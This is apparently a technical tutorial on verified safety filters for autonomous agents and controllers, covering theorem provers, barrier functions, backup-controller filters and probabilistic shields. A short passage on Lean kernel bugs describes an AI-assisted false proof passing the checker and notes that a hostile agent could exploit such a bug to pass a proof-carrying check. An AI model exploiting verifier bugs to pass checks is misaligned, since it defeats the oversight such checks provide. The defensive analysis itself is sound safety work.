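With 100 distances, four speeds and three actions, a model checker has only 1,200 steps to examine. For large hardware designs, it may need an inductive invariant, and engineers often have to supply lemmas by hand. *CIll* and *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) use language models to suggest these lemmas. A bad suggestion wastes time but does not make the proof unsound, because the model checker tests it.

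A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for numbers that satisfy a formula. To check availability, the engineer asks the solver for values of d and v in S from which braking leads out of S. If the solver proves there are none, the obligation holds.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine control programs with physical motion. Its soundness-critical core has under 2,000 lines of code, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). Proof search and invariant generation lie outside the core, so bugs there cannot make it accept a false theorem. Some procedures justify their answers about real arithmetic with proofs, but they scale too poorly for KeYmaera X to use. KeYmaera X can also help connect the theorem to the code. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses KeYmaera X's ModelPlex algorithm to extract a provably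 correct test from the proved model, and filters the agent's actions with that test.

Lean is a general proof assistant. The braking step takes three lines, with both sides doubled to avoid fractions:

```
theorem brake (d v : ℤ) (h : v*(v-1) ≤ 2*d) :
    (v-1)*(v-2) ≤ 2*(d-(v-1)) := by
  nlinarith
```

The command nlinarith searches for a proof. Lean's proof checker, the kernel, then verifies any proof it finds, so readers do not have to trust the search.

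The kernel itself had serious bugs in 2026. In July, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, passed the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of an independent one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a different bug in each. Lean's September release notes (Lean, 2026) describe three more ways to prove a false statement, which an OpenAI researcher found with internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources.

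Lean now comes with several additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still affect it, so *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) recommends also checking proofs with a version translated into another programming language. A single command runs all the kernels.

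Kernel bugs are unlikely to matter for a short proof that an engineer wrote, but they matter more if an AI system supplies the proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a Lean proof to each tool call, so a kernel bug could let a hostile agent past the check.

A sound kernel also cannot detect a badly chosen definition. If a language model defined "crash" as a speed above 3, Lean would accept a proof of G ¬crash for a vehicle that drives over the cliff. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

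### Certificates proposed by language models

The proof does not depend on where the safe set came from, so a language model can propose the set. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose certificates, which are functions that assign a number to each state. For safety problems, the number must be at least zero in the starting states and negative in the unsafe ones, and the system must never move from a state where it is at least zero to one where it is negative. For the cliff, d − v(v − 1)/2 is such a function.

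The language model proposes a certificate and, if the system needs one, a control rule. A program turns them into obligations, tests these on sample states, and then sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean. If a solver finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to revise the certificate. For Lean, a language model writes the proof but cannot change the statement. The pipeline rejects proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or any non-standard axiom.

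In one example with two variables, the language model proposed 1 − x₁² − x₂², so the safe set is a disc. The obligations are close to those for the cliff filter. The starting states must lie in the disc and the unsafe states outside it, the system must move inwards at the boundary, and the control rule must stay within the available range. Solvers proved every condition except the one at the boundary, which contains a cosine. Lean accepted the third attempt to prove that condition.

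The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the language model had a single attempt without feedback. Cao and colleagues then tested how many of the 81 certificates each kind of tool could verify alone.

| Checker | 41 polynomial systems | 40 other systems |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 |
| Both | 41 | 40 |

On the polynomial systems that each could verify, the solvers averaged under two seconds and Lean averaged more than eight minutes. Of 19 certificates that five earlier tools had accepted under their own, often looser, conditions, only 11 passed exact checking.

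These results depend on the solvers as well as Lean, because the solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations without a proof checked by Lean's kernel. A solver bug could therefore let a wrong certificate through. Each certificate for a controlled system also covers only one control rule. Such a rule can establish availability for a filter, as braking does for the cliff, but the filter still needs its own test for every other action it permits.

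## Extend the proof to continuous motion

Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and its controller reads the sensors every 0.1 seconds, so the drone moves 1 metre between samples. The drone is 0.5 metres long, and a barrier 0.3 metres thick begins 0.1 metres in front of it. At the next sample, the whole drone is past the barrier. "Crash" is false at both samples, so the trace satisfies G ¬crash even though the drone hit the barrier between them.

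The induction is correct, but it covers only the states at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the collision happens between two steps. For a physical system, the preservation obligation has to cover the motion during each step as well as the state at the end.

### Braking when the controller acts only at samples

Sampled checks are less likely to miss a vehicle going over a cliff than one crossing a barrier, because a vehicle that has gone over the edge is still beyond it at the next sample. But sampling also changes how early the vehicle has to brake.

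Let d be the distance to the edge in metres and v the speed in m/s. Each second, full braking slows the vehicle by b m/s, and the engine can speed it up by at most a m/s. From speed v, full braking stops the vehicle within v²/(2b) metres, which is 10 metres when v = 10 and b = 5.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) shows that d ≥ v²/(2b) describes the largest safe set for a vehicle that can start braking at any moment (the paper uses b = 1). A filter that acts only every T seconds cannot use this inequality as its test. Suppose T = 0.1 and a = 2, and the vehicle is 10 metres from the edge. If the filter lets it accelerate, it covers 1.01 metres before the next decision and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.40 metres to stop but has only 8.99 left, so it goes over the edge at about 3.8 m/s.

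The filter therefore has to add the distance covered before the next decision to the braking distance from the speed reached by then:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

With the same numbers, this gives 1 + 0.01 + 10.404, or 11.41 metres.

To prove that this test works, let S be the set of states with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b), and assume that the vehicle starts in S.

- **Preservation while accelerating:** At a time t after the decision, the vehicle is still in S if d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b), where d and v are the values at the decision. The right-hand side grows with t, so passing the test for t = T covers every earlier moment.
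- **Preservation while braking:** The distance to the edge shrinks at rate v. The braking distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant until the vehicle stops.
- **Availability:** Braking keeps the vehicle in S from any state in S, so the filter can always permit it.
- **Exclusion:** v²/(2b) is never negative, so d ≥ 0 throughout S.

The filter can be more permissive if it replaces a with the acceleration the agent actually proposes. At 10 m/s, the required distances are:

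| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| +2 | 11.41 |
| 0 | 11.00 |
| −2 | 10.59 |
| −5 | 10.00 |

The time between decisions strongly affects the distance the vehicle needs. With one decision per second instead of ten, it would need 25.4 metres before it could accelerate. The proof also assumes that the brakes respond at once and that the sensors are exact. The engineer has to check both assumptions on the running system.

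### Differential dynamic logic

The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check this argument by machine. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which one formula describes both the control program and the motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α. For the vehicle, with a ≥ 0, b > 0 and T > 0, the theorem is:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b)  →
[ ( ( ?(d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v+aT)²/(2b)); u := a
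      ∪  u := −b
      ∪  ?(v = 0); u := 0 );
    t := 0;
    { d′ = −v, v′ = u, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
  )* ]  d ≥ 0
```

A question mark introduces a test that a run must pass to continue, and ∪ marks a choice between alternatives. Here the vehicle can accelerate if it passes the test, brake at any time, or stand still if it has stopped. The line in braces describes the motion, where a prime marks a rate of change. The condition after & limits how long the motion can last. The star repeats the whole program any number of times.

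The motion may end at any moment up to T, so "every run" includes runs that end between two samples. If the vehicle could be over the edge at such a moment, the theorem would be false.

The user supplies the condition that each repetition preserves, here the definition of S. The prover then reduces the theorem to statements about real numbers. For braking, it only has to show that the rate of change of d − v²/(2b) is zero, so it does not have to solve the equations of motion. This is useful for systems whose equations have no simple solution.

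The result covers all speeds, distances and values of the constants. However, the proof requires explicit equations of motion, and a person often has to find the invariant. Known procedures for real arithmetic can also take impractically long when there are many variables. An unfinished proof does not show that the system is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't apply if the controller ever takes longer than T to make its next decision.

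### A grid that errs on the safe side

For more complicated requirements, an engineer may prefer to compute the safe set by solving a game. The game needs finitely many states, which the engineer can get by dividing distance and speed into cells. The rounding has to be pessimistic, so the model rounds distance down and speed up.

For the vehicle with b = 5 and T = 0.1, suitable cells are 0.025 metres by 0.5 m/s. The width of the speed cells equals the speed lost in one braking step. If they were 1 m/s wide, the speed of a vehicle that braked from 10 to 9.5 m/s would be rounded back up to 10. Braking would never slow the vehicle in the model, and the computation would remove every state in which the vehicle moves.

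To carry a proof from the grid to the real vehicle, pair a real state (d, v) with a grid state (D, V) whenever d ≥ D and v ≤ V. The real vehicle is then at least as far from the edge as its grid counterpart, and no faster. Two facts make the proof work:

1. If paired states take the same action, the next real state is paired with one of the next grid states. A vehicle that is farther away and slower remains so under the same acceleration, and the rounding only increases the margin.
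2. If the real vehicle has crashed, so has its grid counterpart, because D is never larger than d.

By induction, every trace of the real vehicle has a matching trace on the grid. So if the filter prevents every crash on the grid, it also prevents every crash of the real vehicle. A pairing with the first property is called a simulation relation. To cover the drone's barrier, the grid would also have to label a step as a crash if the drone would touch the barrier at any point during that step.

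The grid blocks some safe states. For example, at 9.6 m/s and 9.5 metres from the edge, full braking stops the vehicle within 9.22 metres. But the grid rounds the speed up to 10 m/s, which requires 10 metres, so the filter never lets the vehicle enter this state. Smaller cells would block fewer safe states, but the grid already has about 240,000 cells for distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s. Halving both cell widths would quadruple this number.

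### Reachable sets

A filter can avoid a fixed grid by computing which states the system could reach from its current one. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so programs compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no crash states, the real system cannot crash.

This computation has to cover the whole time between samples. If the drone can accelerate at −5 to +2 m/s², its front will be between 0.975 and 1.01 metres further on after 0.1 seconds. All these positions are past the barrier, so checking only them would miss the collision. To detect it, the computation needs to include every position the front can occupy during the interval, which is everything from 0 to 1.01 metres.

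In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan use reachable sets to enforce any LTL safety property on a system with continuous states. The filter tracks the formula with an automaton. It also has a backup controller and a region of combined physical and automaton states from which the backup can satisfy the formula forever. At each step, the agent proposes a sequence of future actions. The filter accepts the next action only if the whole predicted set of states ends up in the backup's region without violating the formula, and it stores the rest of the sequence. If the next proposal fails the test, the filter follows the stored sequence back to the region and hands over to the backup.

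The theorem guarantees that the formula holds for every disturbance within the stated limits, provided the system starts in the backup's region. If the predicted sets are much larger than the true ones, the filter may reject a good agent. The model of Abate and colleagues also uses discrete time steps, so it covers the time between samples only if the labels cover that time.

The movements of other road users may be the hardest part to model. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a model of the vehicle is often available, but their future movements are very uncertain. If the specification is loose or the model is pessimistic, standing still may be the only action the filter can verify at a busy junction.

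Sarwar and colleagues use reachability to decide when to act between samples. They describe the requirement as a hybrid automaton, which has finitely many modes, such as accelerating and cruising, each with its own equations of motion. In their cruise-control example, the car's controller issues commands once a second. Without the filter, these commands eventually bring the car closer to the car ahead than the 10-metre minimum.

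The filter predicts when the car will reach the limit of its current mode. In a single simulated run, with the car ahead moving at constant speed, the gap fell to 100 metres at 5.22 seconds, and the filter inserted a command to stop accelerating. At 10.67 seconds the gap fell to 70 metres, and the filter inserted a command to slow down. The filter took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average. The method works only for restricted classes of hybrid automata, because no algorithm can decide which states are reachable for hybrid automata in general.

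### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it, like the certificates that Cao and colleagues' language model proposes. Continuous time has no next step to check, so preservation becomes a condition on the rate of change of h. Hobbs and colleagues cite Nagumo's theorem, which says that, under some smoothness conditions, the system stays in the set exactly when h is never falling at the boundary, where h = 0.

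A filter that did nothing until the boundary would have to intervene abruptly. Barrier methods therefore use a condition that applies throughout the safe set:

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h under the chosen action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the inequality. For many systems, finding this action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

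For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2b) works. If u is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/b). With α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes

u ≤ −b + bγh/v.

With γ = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the barrier filter lets the vehicle accelerate at 2 m/s² when it is 24 metres from the edge. At 14 metres the vehicle has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres at the full 5 m/s². The filter with the sampled test would let it accelerate until it was 11.41 metres away and then make it brake hard. The barrier filter is smoother but intervenes earlier.

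If the inequality holds at every moment, the vehicle stays in the safe set. The difficulty is finding a function h for which some available action always satisfies it. Three things can go wrong:

- **The function ignores the controls.** The obvious choice h = d gives ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. The filter then has no inequality that braking could satisfy, even with unlimited brakes.
- **The actuators are too weak.** Suppose a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s². At 10 metres and 10 m/s, the inequality still requires 5, so the optimisation has no solution. The engineer has to build h from the braking that is really available, which here means a stopping distance of 16.7 metres.
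- **The controller samples too slowly.** With γ = 20 and a distance of 10.5 metres, the inequality permits coasting. After 0.1 seconds the vehicle is 9.5 metres from the edge and needs 10 to stop. A smaller γ avoids this, as does the sampled test.

An engineer can make the program return the action that violates the inequality least, so that it always has an answer, but the proof does not cover what happens after a violation.

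### Constraints that leave no action

Barrier constraints can conflict, like the water tank's separate filters. For example, a pedestrian ahead may require braking at 3 m/s² or more while a truck close behind requires 2 m/s² or less. Availability is harder to check when there are infinitely many states and actions.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a program to check before deployment whether some action will satisfy all the rules, whatever the robot's sensors report. They write the rules in an extension of LTL that allows comparisons between numbers. The check may never finish if rules can refer back to earlier values without limit, so they restrict it to rules whose relevant next values follow from the current state and action.

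Their robot steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. One rule limits each forward movement to the measured free distance, so the rule covers the whole movement. Another forbids turning towards obstacles that are too close. These rules prevented collisions but often left the robot moving back and forth, so a third rule forbids the robot from repeating roughly the same action in roughly the same place for a number of steps.

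The third rule can use up all the safe actions. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a state with no permitted action. A finer action grid makes fewer actions count as repetitions.

| Steps remembered | Action grid size 3 | Action grid size 5 | Action grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered steps and the finest grid, the filter would have passed on testing alone because all 500 episodes went well, but the check showed that the robot could still run out of actions.

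The team used a version that passed the check to compare five agents over 500 runs each. Without a filter, the two fully trained agents collided in about 3 percent of runs, and a third agent, which received no lidar data, collided in 78 percent. The collision rules reduced the measured rate to zero for all five. With the rule against repetition and a search for the closest safe action, the agent without lidar reached its target in 69 percent of runs instead of 22. However, it again collided in about 1 percent of runs, because the filter's lidar had too few beams to detect every obstacle.

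### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits in seconds to LTL's operators and uses comparisons such as v ≤ 0.1 in place of atomic propositions. For example,

G(stop → F[0,2] (v ≤ 0.1))

means that after every stop signal, the speed falls to 0.1 m/s or less within two seconds.

STL also has a numerical measure of how well a signal satisfies a formula, called robustness. For v ≤ 0.1, it is 0.1 − v. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. If the vehicle brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s², it stops after two seconds, and the robustness of the part after the arrow is 0.1. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it is still moving at 1 m/s after two seconds, and the robustness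 is −0.9.

Robustness can also rule out a collision between samples for the drone. At 10 m/s, the drone is never more than 0.5 metres from its position at the nearest sample, so if its gap to the barrier is more than 0.5 metres at every sample, it cannot touch the barrier in between. In the opening example, the gap was 0.1 metres at both samples, so the trace would fail this stricter test.

A filter for an STL formula needs to plan ahead and keep a record of the recent past. In *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, Baird and Coogan give an example in which a value must stay within 10 percent of its target, but may leave this range for up to two seconds if it then stays inside for two seconds. Once the value leaves the range, the filter has to ensure that it returns in time.

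At each step, their filter looks for a sequence of future actions that satisfies the formula for the planned steps and for recent steps whose time limits have not yet passed. The plan must also end in a set of states from which a known strategy satisfies the formula forever. Without this condition, a plan could satisfy the formula up to its final step and then leave no way to continue. If the system starts in a state with such a plan, the theorem guarantees that one will exist at every later step.

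The filter took about 10 milliseconds per step when steps were one second long, and 43 milliseconds when they were a quarter of a second. The optimisation problem is NP-hard in general, so the method suits short time limits and fairly simple formulas. The theorem assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly, and it covers only the sampled steps.

As with numerical LTL rules, the filter must not treat related comparisons as independent propositions. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues compute an engine filter that never requires the air-fuel error to be both below 0.02 and at least 0.2.

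They also found that a value can satisfy the formula and still be a poor choice. If the limit is 0.2, a solver may replace a bad value with −0.19 even though the neighbouring values are close to zero, but the engine needs a steady signal. Their filter therefore first predicts a value from recent ones and uses the prediction if it satisfies the constraints.

### Filters that simulate a backup controller

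In all but the simplest systems, a formula for a large safe set is hard to find. A filter can do without one if it has a backup controller, such as full braking, and can test one state at a time:

1. Predict the state at the next sample if the proposed action takes effect.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. Permit the action if the whole simulated trajectory is safe and ends where the backup can remain safe forever. Otherwise, run the backup.

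For a car, a suitable end is a standstill in a safe place. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling at a safe altitude for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft.

The proof is again by induction. Suppose the filter starts with a safe backup trajectory. Each action it permits leads to a state that also has a safe backup trajectory, and if it rejects an action, the previous trajectory is still available. The backup controller can be an unverified neural network because the filter checks every trajectory before relying on it. If the network fails to produce a safe trajectory, the filter follows the last safe one.

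This method needs an accurate model and enough computing power to run the simulation in time. Prediction errors grow with the length of the trajectory. Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation checks only finitely many points, so strictly speaking it proves nothing about the motion between them. They consider such a check good enough for most purposes, but a proof needs an extra margin, like the drone's 0.5 metres.

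A backup filter can be safe and still prevent the agent from doing its job. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three designs:

- **Model predictive shielding** follows the agent for one more step and then tests the backup, as in the procedure above.
- **Backup CBF** uses the backup trajectory to construct barrier inequalities and adjusts the agent's action to satisfy them.
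- **gatekeeper** searches for the longest time it can follow the agent before a safe switch to the backup.

In one simulation, a robot must travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup is to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the car's backup is to change to an empty lane farther over. The table shows averages over five runs.

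| Filter | Hallway: agent's action unchanged | Hallway: reached goal | Highway: agent's action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket because they only checked plans that switch to the backup immediately or one step later. gatekeeper can also accept a longer plan that reaches the goal, where the robot is safe, before the obstacle returns. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the agent's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. The longer search took 10.9 milliseconds in the hallway, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference.

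Five runs per task is a small sample, and the result depends on the choice of backup. gatekeeper also has to predict the agent's actions, for an average of six seconds in these tests. The simple controllers in the study are easy to predict. If an agent is still learning or chooses actions at random, the prediction may be wrong, and a guarantee based on a wrong prediction would not hold.

### Auto GCAS

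A backup filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

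Here the agent is a human pilot, and the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes control until the aircraft is clear. Versions for small drones and cargo planes may choose between three or more manoeuvres, and a popular rule is to wait until only one of them would still avoid the ground.

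An automatic recovery must begin early enough to avoid the ground but late enough that pilots don't find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

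The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it needs has failed. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

In LTL, the requirement therefore has the form G(enabled → ¬crash), which is weaker than G ¬crash because "enabled" excludes all these situations. No filter can enforce even this weaker formula if the system becomes enabled when the aircraft is already too low to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent. This increased test pilots' trust in the system, but it is a different kind of claim from a proof about every trace.

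## Handle environments that involve chance

Suppose the cliff vehicle's brake fails with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. When it fails, the vehicle keeps its speed for that step. The safety game treats a failure as a move the environment may choose, so the environment can make the brake fail at every step. A vehicle at speed 1 then eventually goes over the edge, however far away the edge is. The computed safe set therefore contains only states in which the vehicle is standing still.

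To get a useful vehicle, the engineer has to accept some risk. The requirement G ¬crash becomes a limit on the probability of breaking it:

P(G ¬crash) ≥ 1 − p

With p = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred may end in a crash.

### The crash probability of the cliff vehicle

Let C(d, v) be the probability of an eventual crash if the vehicle has d free cells and speed v and brakes at every step. It is 1 if d is negative and 0 if the vehicle has stopped safely. Otherwise the brake either works or fails:

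```
C(d, v) = 0.99 · C(d − (v−1), v−1) + 0.01 · C(d − v, v)
```

Constant braking is the safest behaviour in this model, so C is also the lowest crash probability that any agent or filter can achieve. At speed 3, C depends on the distance as follows.

| Free cells | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash probability | 2.97% | 2.00% | 1.02% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

At speed 3 with 3 free cells, the vehicle avoids a crash only if all three braking steps work, so the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. With 6 free cells, it crashes only if the brake fails at least twice. To keep the probability of a crash within a limit of 1 percent, the vehicle needs 6 free cells, twice as many as with a perfect brake.

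### How small risks accumulate

If each step carries a crash probability of p, given that no crash has happened yet, the probability of a crash within H steps is

1 − (1 − p)^H

If the risk per step is p = 0.0001, the total risk over H = 10,000 steps is 63 percent. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. To keep the total risk at 1 percent over the same period, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

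The same formula applies to repeated manoeuvres. If the vehicle approaches a cliff 1,000 times and each time starts braking at speed 3 with 6 free cells, the 0.04 percent risk per approach grows to 33 percent over all 1,000. A limit such as "at most 1 percent" must therefore specify a period, such as one approach, one day or the vehicle's lifetime.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

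Many filters for uncertain environments check each action separately. They permit an action if, from the current state onwards, the crash probability can still be kept below a threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use a small model in which this goes wrong. It has three stages:

- In each of the first two stages, the agent chooses between a cautious action without risk and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1.
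- In the third stage, the agent fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does.

Suppose the limit is 20 percent. If the agent takes the risky action in the first stage and is careful afterwards, the total failure probability is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, so the filter permits the action. If the agent takes the risky action again in the second stage, the risk from that point onwards is also 19 percent, so the filter permits that too. But an agent that takes both risky actions has a failure probability of 27.1 percent, which is over the limit. Whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on the first, so the filter has to keep track of past risks.

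A threshold relative to the safest available action has a different weakness. If that action has no risk, the threshold rules out every action that has any. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest available risk, so when the lowest risk is zero, the limit is zero too. A cliff vehicle standing 10 cells from the edge could accelerate to speed 1 and then brake with a crash probability of 10⁻²⁰, but standing still has no risk, so the filter never lets the vehicle start.

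Some filters also limit how far ahead they look. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested different lookaheads with a threshold of 5 percent. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one that gives more reward, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With lookaheads of 6 to 75 steps, the filter let the agent learn to take the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of runs were unsafe, but with 100 steps or more, no runs were unsafe. In another task, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, a longer lookahead reduced the unsafe share from 47.1 percent at 6 steps to 4.0 percent at 100. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the unsafe share stayed at about 8 percent for every lookahead, and the filter rarely found an action below the threshold and mostly fell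 back on the safest ones available.

### Why no filter can have both guarantees

For the requirement "never crash", one filter can guarantee safety and also leave every safe agent alone. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible once the limit on the crash probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They call an agent's complete plan a policy. It specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The two guarantees are:

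- **Strong safety:** with the filter in place, every policy stays within the limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the filter never changes a policy that already stays within the limit.

The proof needs only five states. A fair coin sends the agent to state 1 or state 2. In each, the agent can take a harmless action, which leads to a safe end state, or a fatal one, which leads to a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50 percent.

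Suppose the coin sends the agent to state 1 and it proposes the fatal action. The filter can respond in two ways:

1. **It blocks the action.** The agent may have planned to be harmless in state 2. Its policy then has a crash probability of exactly 50 percent, which is within the limit, so the filter has interfered with a safe policy.
2. **It permits the action.** To stay within the limit, the filter must then block the fatal action in state 2. This interferes with another safe policy, which is harmless in state 1 and fatal in state 2.

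The right decision in state 1 depends on what the agent would have done in state 2, but a run that reaches state 1 never gives the filter that information. The theorem therefore covers filters that have access only to the agent's choices along the current run. A filter that could inspect the whole policy in advance could distinguish the cases.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated filters

Heck and colleagues describe two filters that each keep one of the guarantees. The optimistic filter assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. For each choice in the run, it multiplies the probability of getting that far by how much the choice raises the crash probability above the lowest one achievable from that state. It permits the agent's choices until the sum of these products exceeds the limit minus the lowest crash probability achievable from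 the start. This filter never interferes with a safe policy, but it can permit unsafe ones.

The pessimistic filter treats the agent as if it would act as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy and permits risky actions only once the total is large enough. It guarantees that the limit is met but often blocks safe agents.

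A filter is saturated if it guarantees the limit but would no longer do so if it permitted any additional policy. The coin example has several saturated filters.

| Filter | Fatal action in state 1 | Fatal action in state 2 | Highest possible crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | permits | permits | 100% |
| Pessimistic | blocks | blocks | 0% |
| Saturated, version A | permits | blocks | 50% |
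| Saturated, version B | blocks | permits | 50% |

Other saturated filters divide the risk, for example by letting the agent take the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in each state. None of these filters is more permissive than the others, so the engineer has to decide where the agent may take its risks.

The general proof that saturated filters exist uses the axiom of choice and does not give a way to compute one. Heck and colleagues instead build a filter from recorded runs. They start with a filter that permits only the safest actions, then go through the agent's recorded choices one by one, permitting each choice that keeps the highest crash probability of any permitted policy within the limit. The order matters because permitting an unimportant choice early can use up so much of the allowed risk that a more useful choice has to be rejected later.

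The same method works while the agent is running, but the filter may change only between runs. Suppose it changed during a run of the coin example. Whether the agent reached state 1 or state 2, the filter would permit the fatal action there because it had not yet permitted anything risky. The agent would then crash in every run, even though each filter used was safe.

The team tested the filters on three grid worlds and a power-management task, with three agents and three limits for each. The table shows a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20 percent and an agent trained without regard to safety.

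| Filter | Crash probability | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from recorded runs, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The pessimistic filter was no more permissive than the one that allows only the safest actions, and the optimistic filter did not reduce the risk. Its 24.2 percent differs slightly from 24.0 because it comes from simulation. The filters built from runs used most of the permitted risk. Removing the memory saved storage but made the filter much stricter here, although in the power-management task it sometimes made the filter more permissive.

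The filter with a fixed margin above the safest action tended to permit almost everything or almost nothing. In a few cases it stayed within the limit and permitted more actions than the filters built from runs. With a random agent in the drone task, for example, it permitted 83.9 percent of actions at a crash probability of 5.2 percent, while the filter built from recorded runs permitted 72.2 percent. But its construction does not ensure that it stays within the limit. In the power-management task, it left a crash probability of 47.9 percent unchanged even when the limit was 1 percent.

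The new filters are fast enough for many uses. Even the one that updates itself handled at least 700 decisions a second on models with up to 87,000 states. In the tests, the filters that use recorded runs had a million steps of data, but 40,000 steps worked almost as well in most cases. All the new filters require a model with exact probabilities.

### Carrying a risk budget

A filter can also keep the remaining risk as a number in its memory. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this number starts at the limit p. At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a budget for every state that might come next. The filter checks two conditions:

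- The budget for each next state is at least the lowest violation probability achievable from there.
- The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no larger than the current budget.

Suppose the cliff vehicle has 5 free cells, a speed of 3 and a budget of 2 percent, and it brakes. With probability 1 percent the brake fails and the vehicle reaches (2,3), where a crash is unavoidable. This state requires a budget of 100 percent, which uses up 1 of the 2 percentage points. If the brake works, the vehicle reaches (3,2) with a budget of at most 0.01/0.99, or 1.01 percent. Holding its speed there would lead to (1,2), where the crash probability is at least 1.99 percent, so the filter makes it brake again. With an initial budget of 4 percent, it would have had 3.03 percent left and could have held its speed.

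The expected budget never rises, so it never exceeds p. A run that has violated the requirement has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected budget, and therefore at most p.

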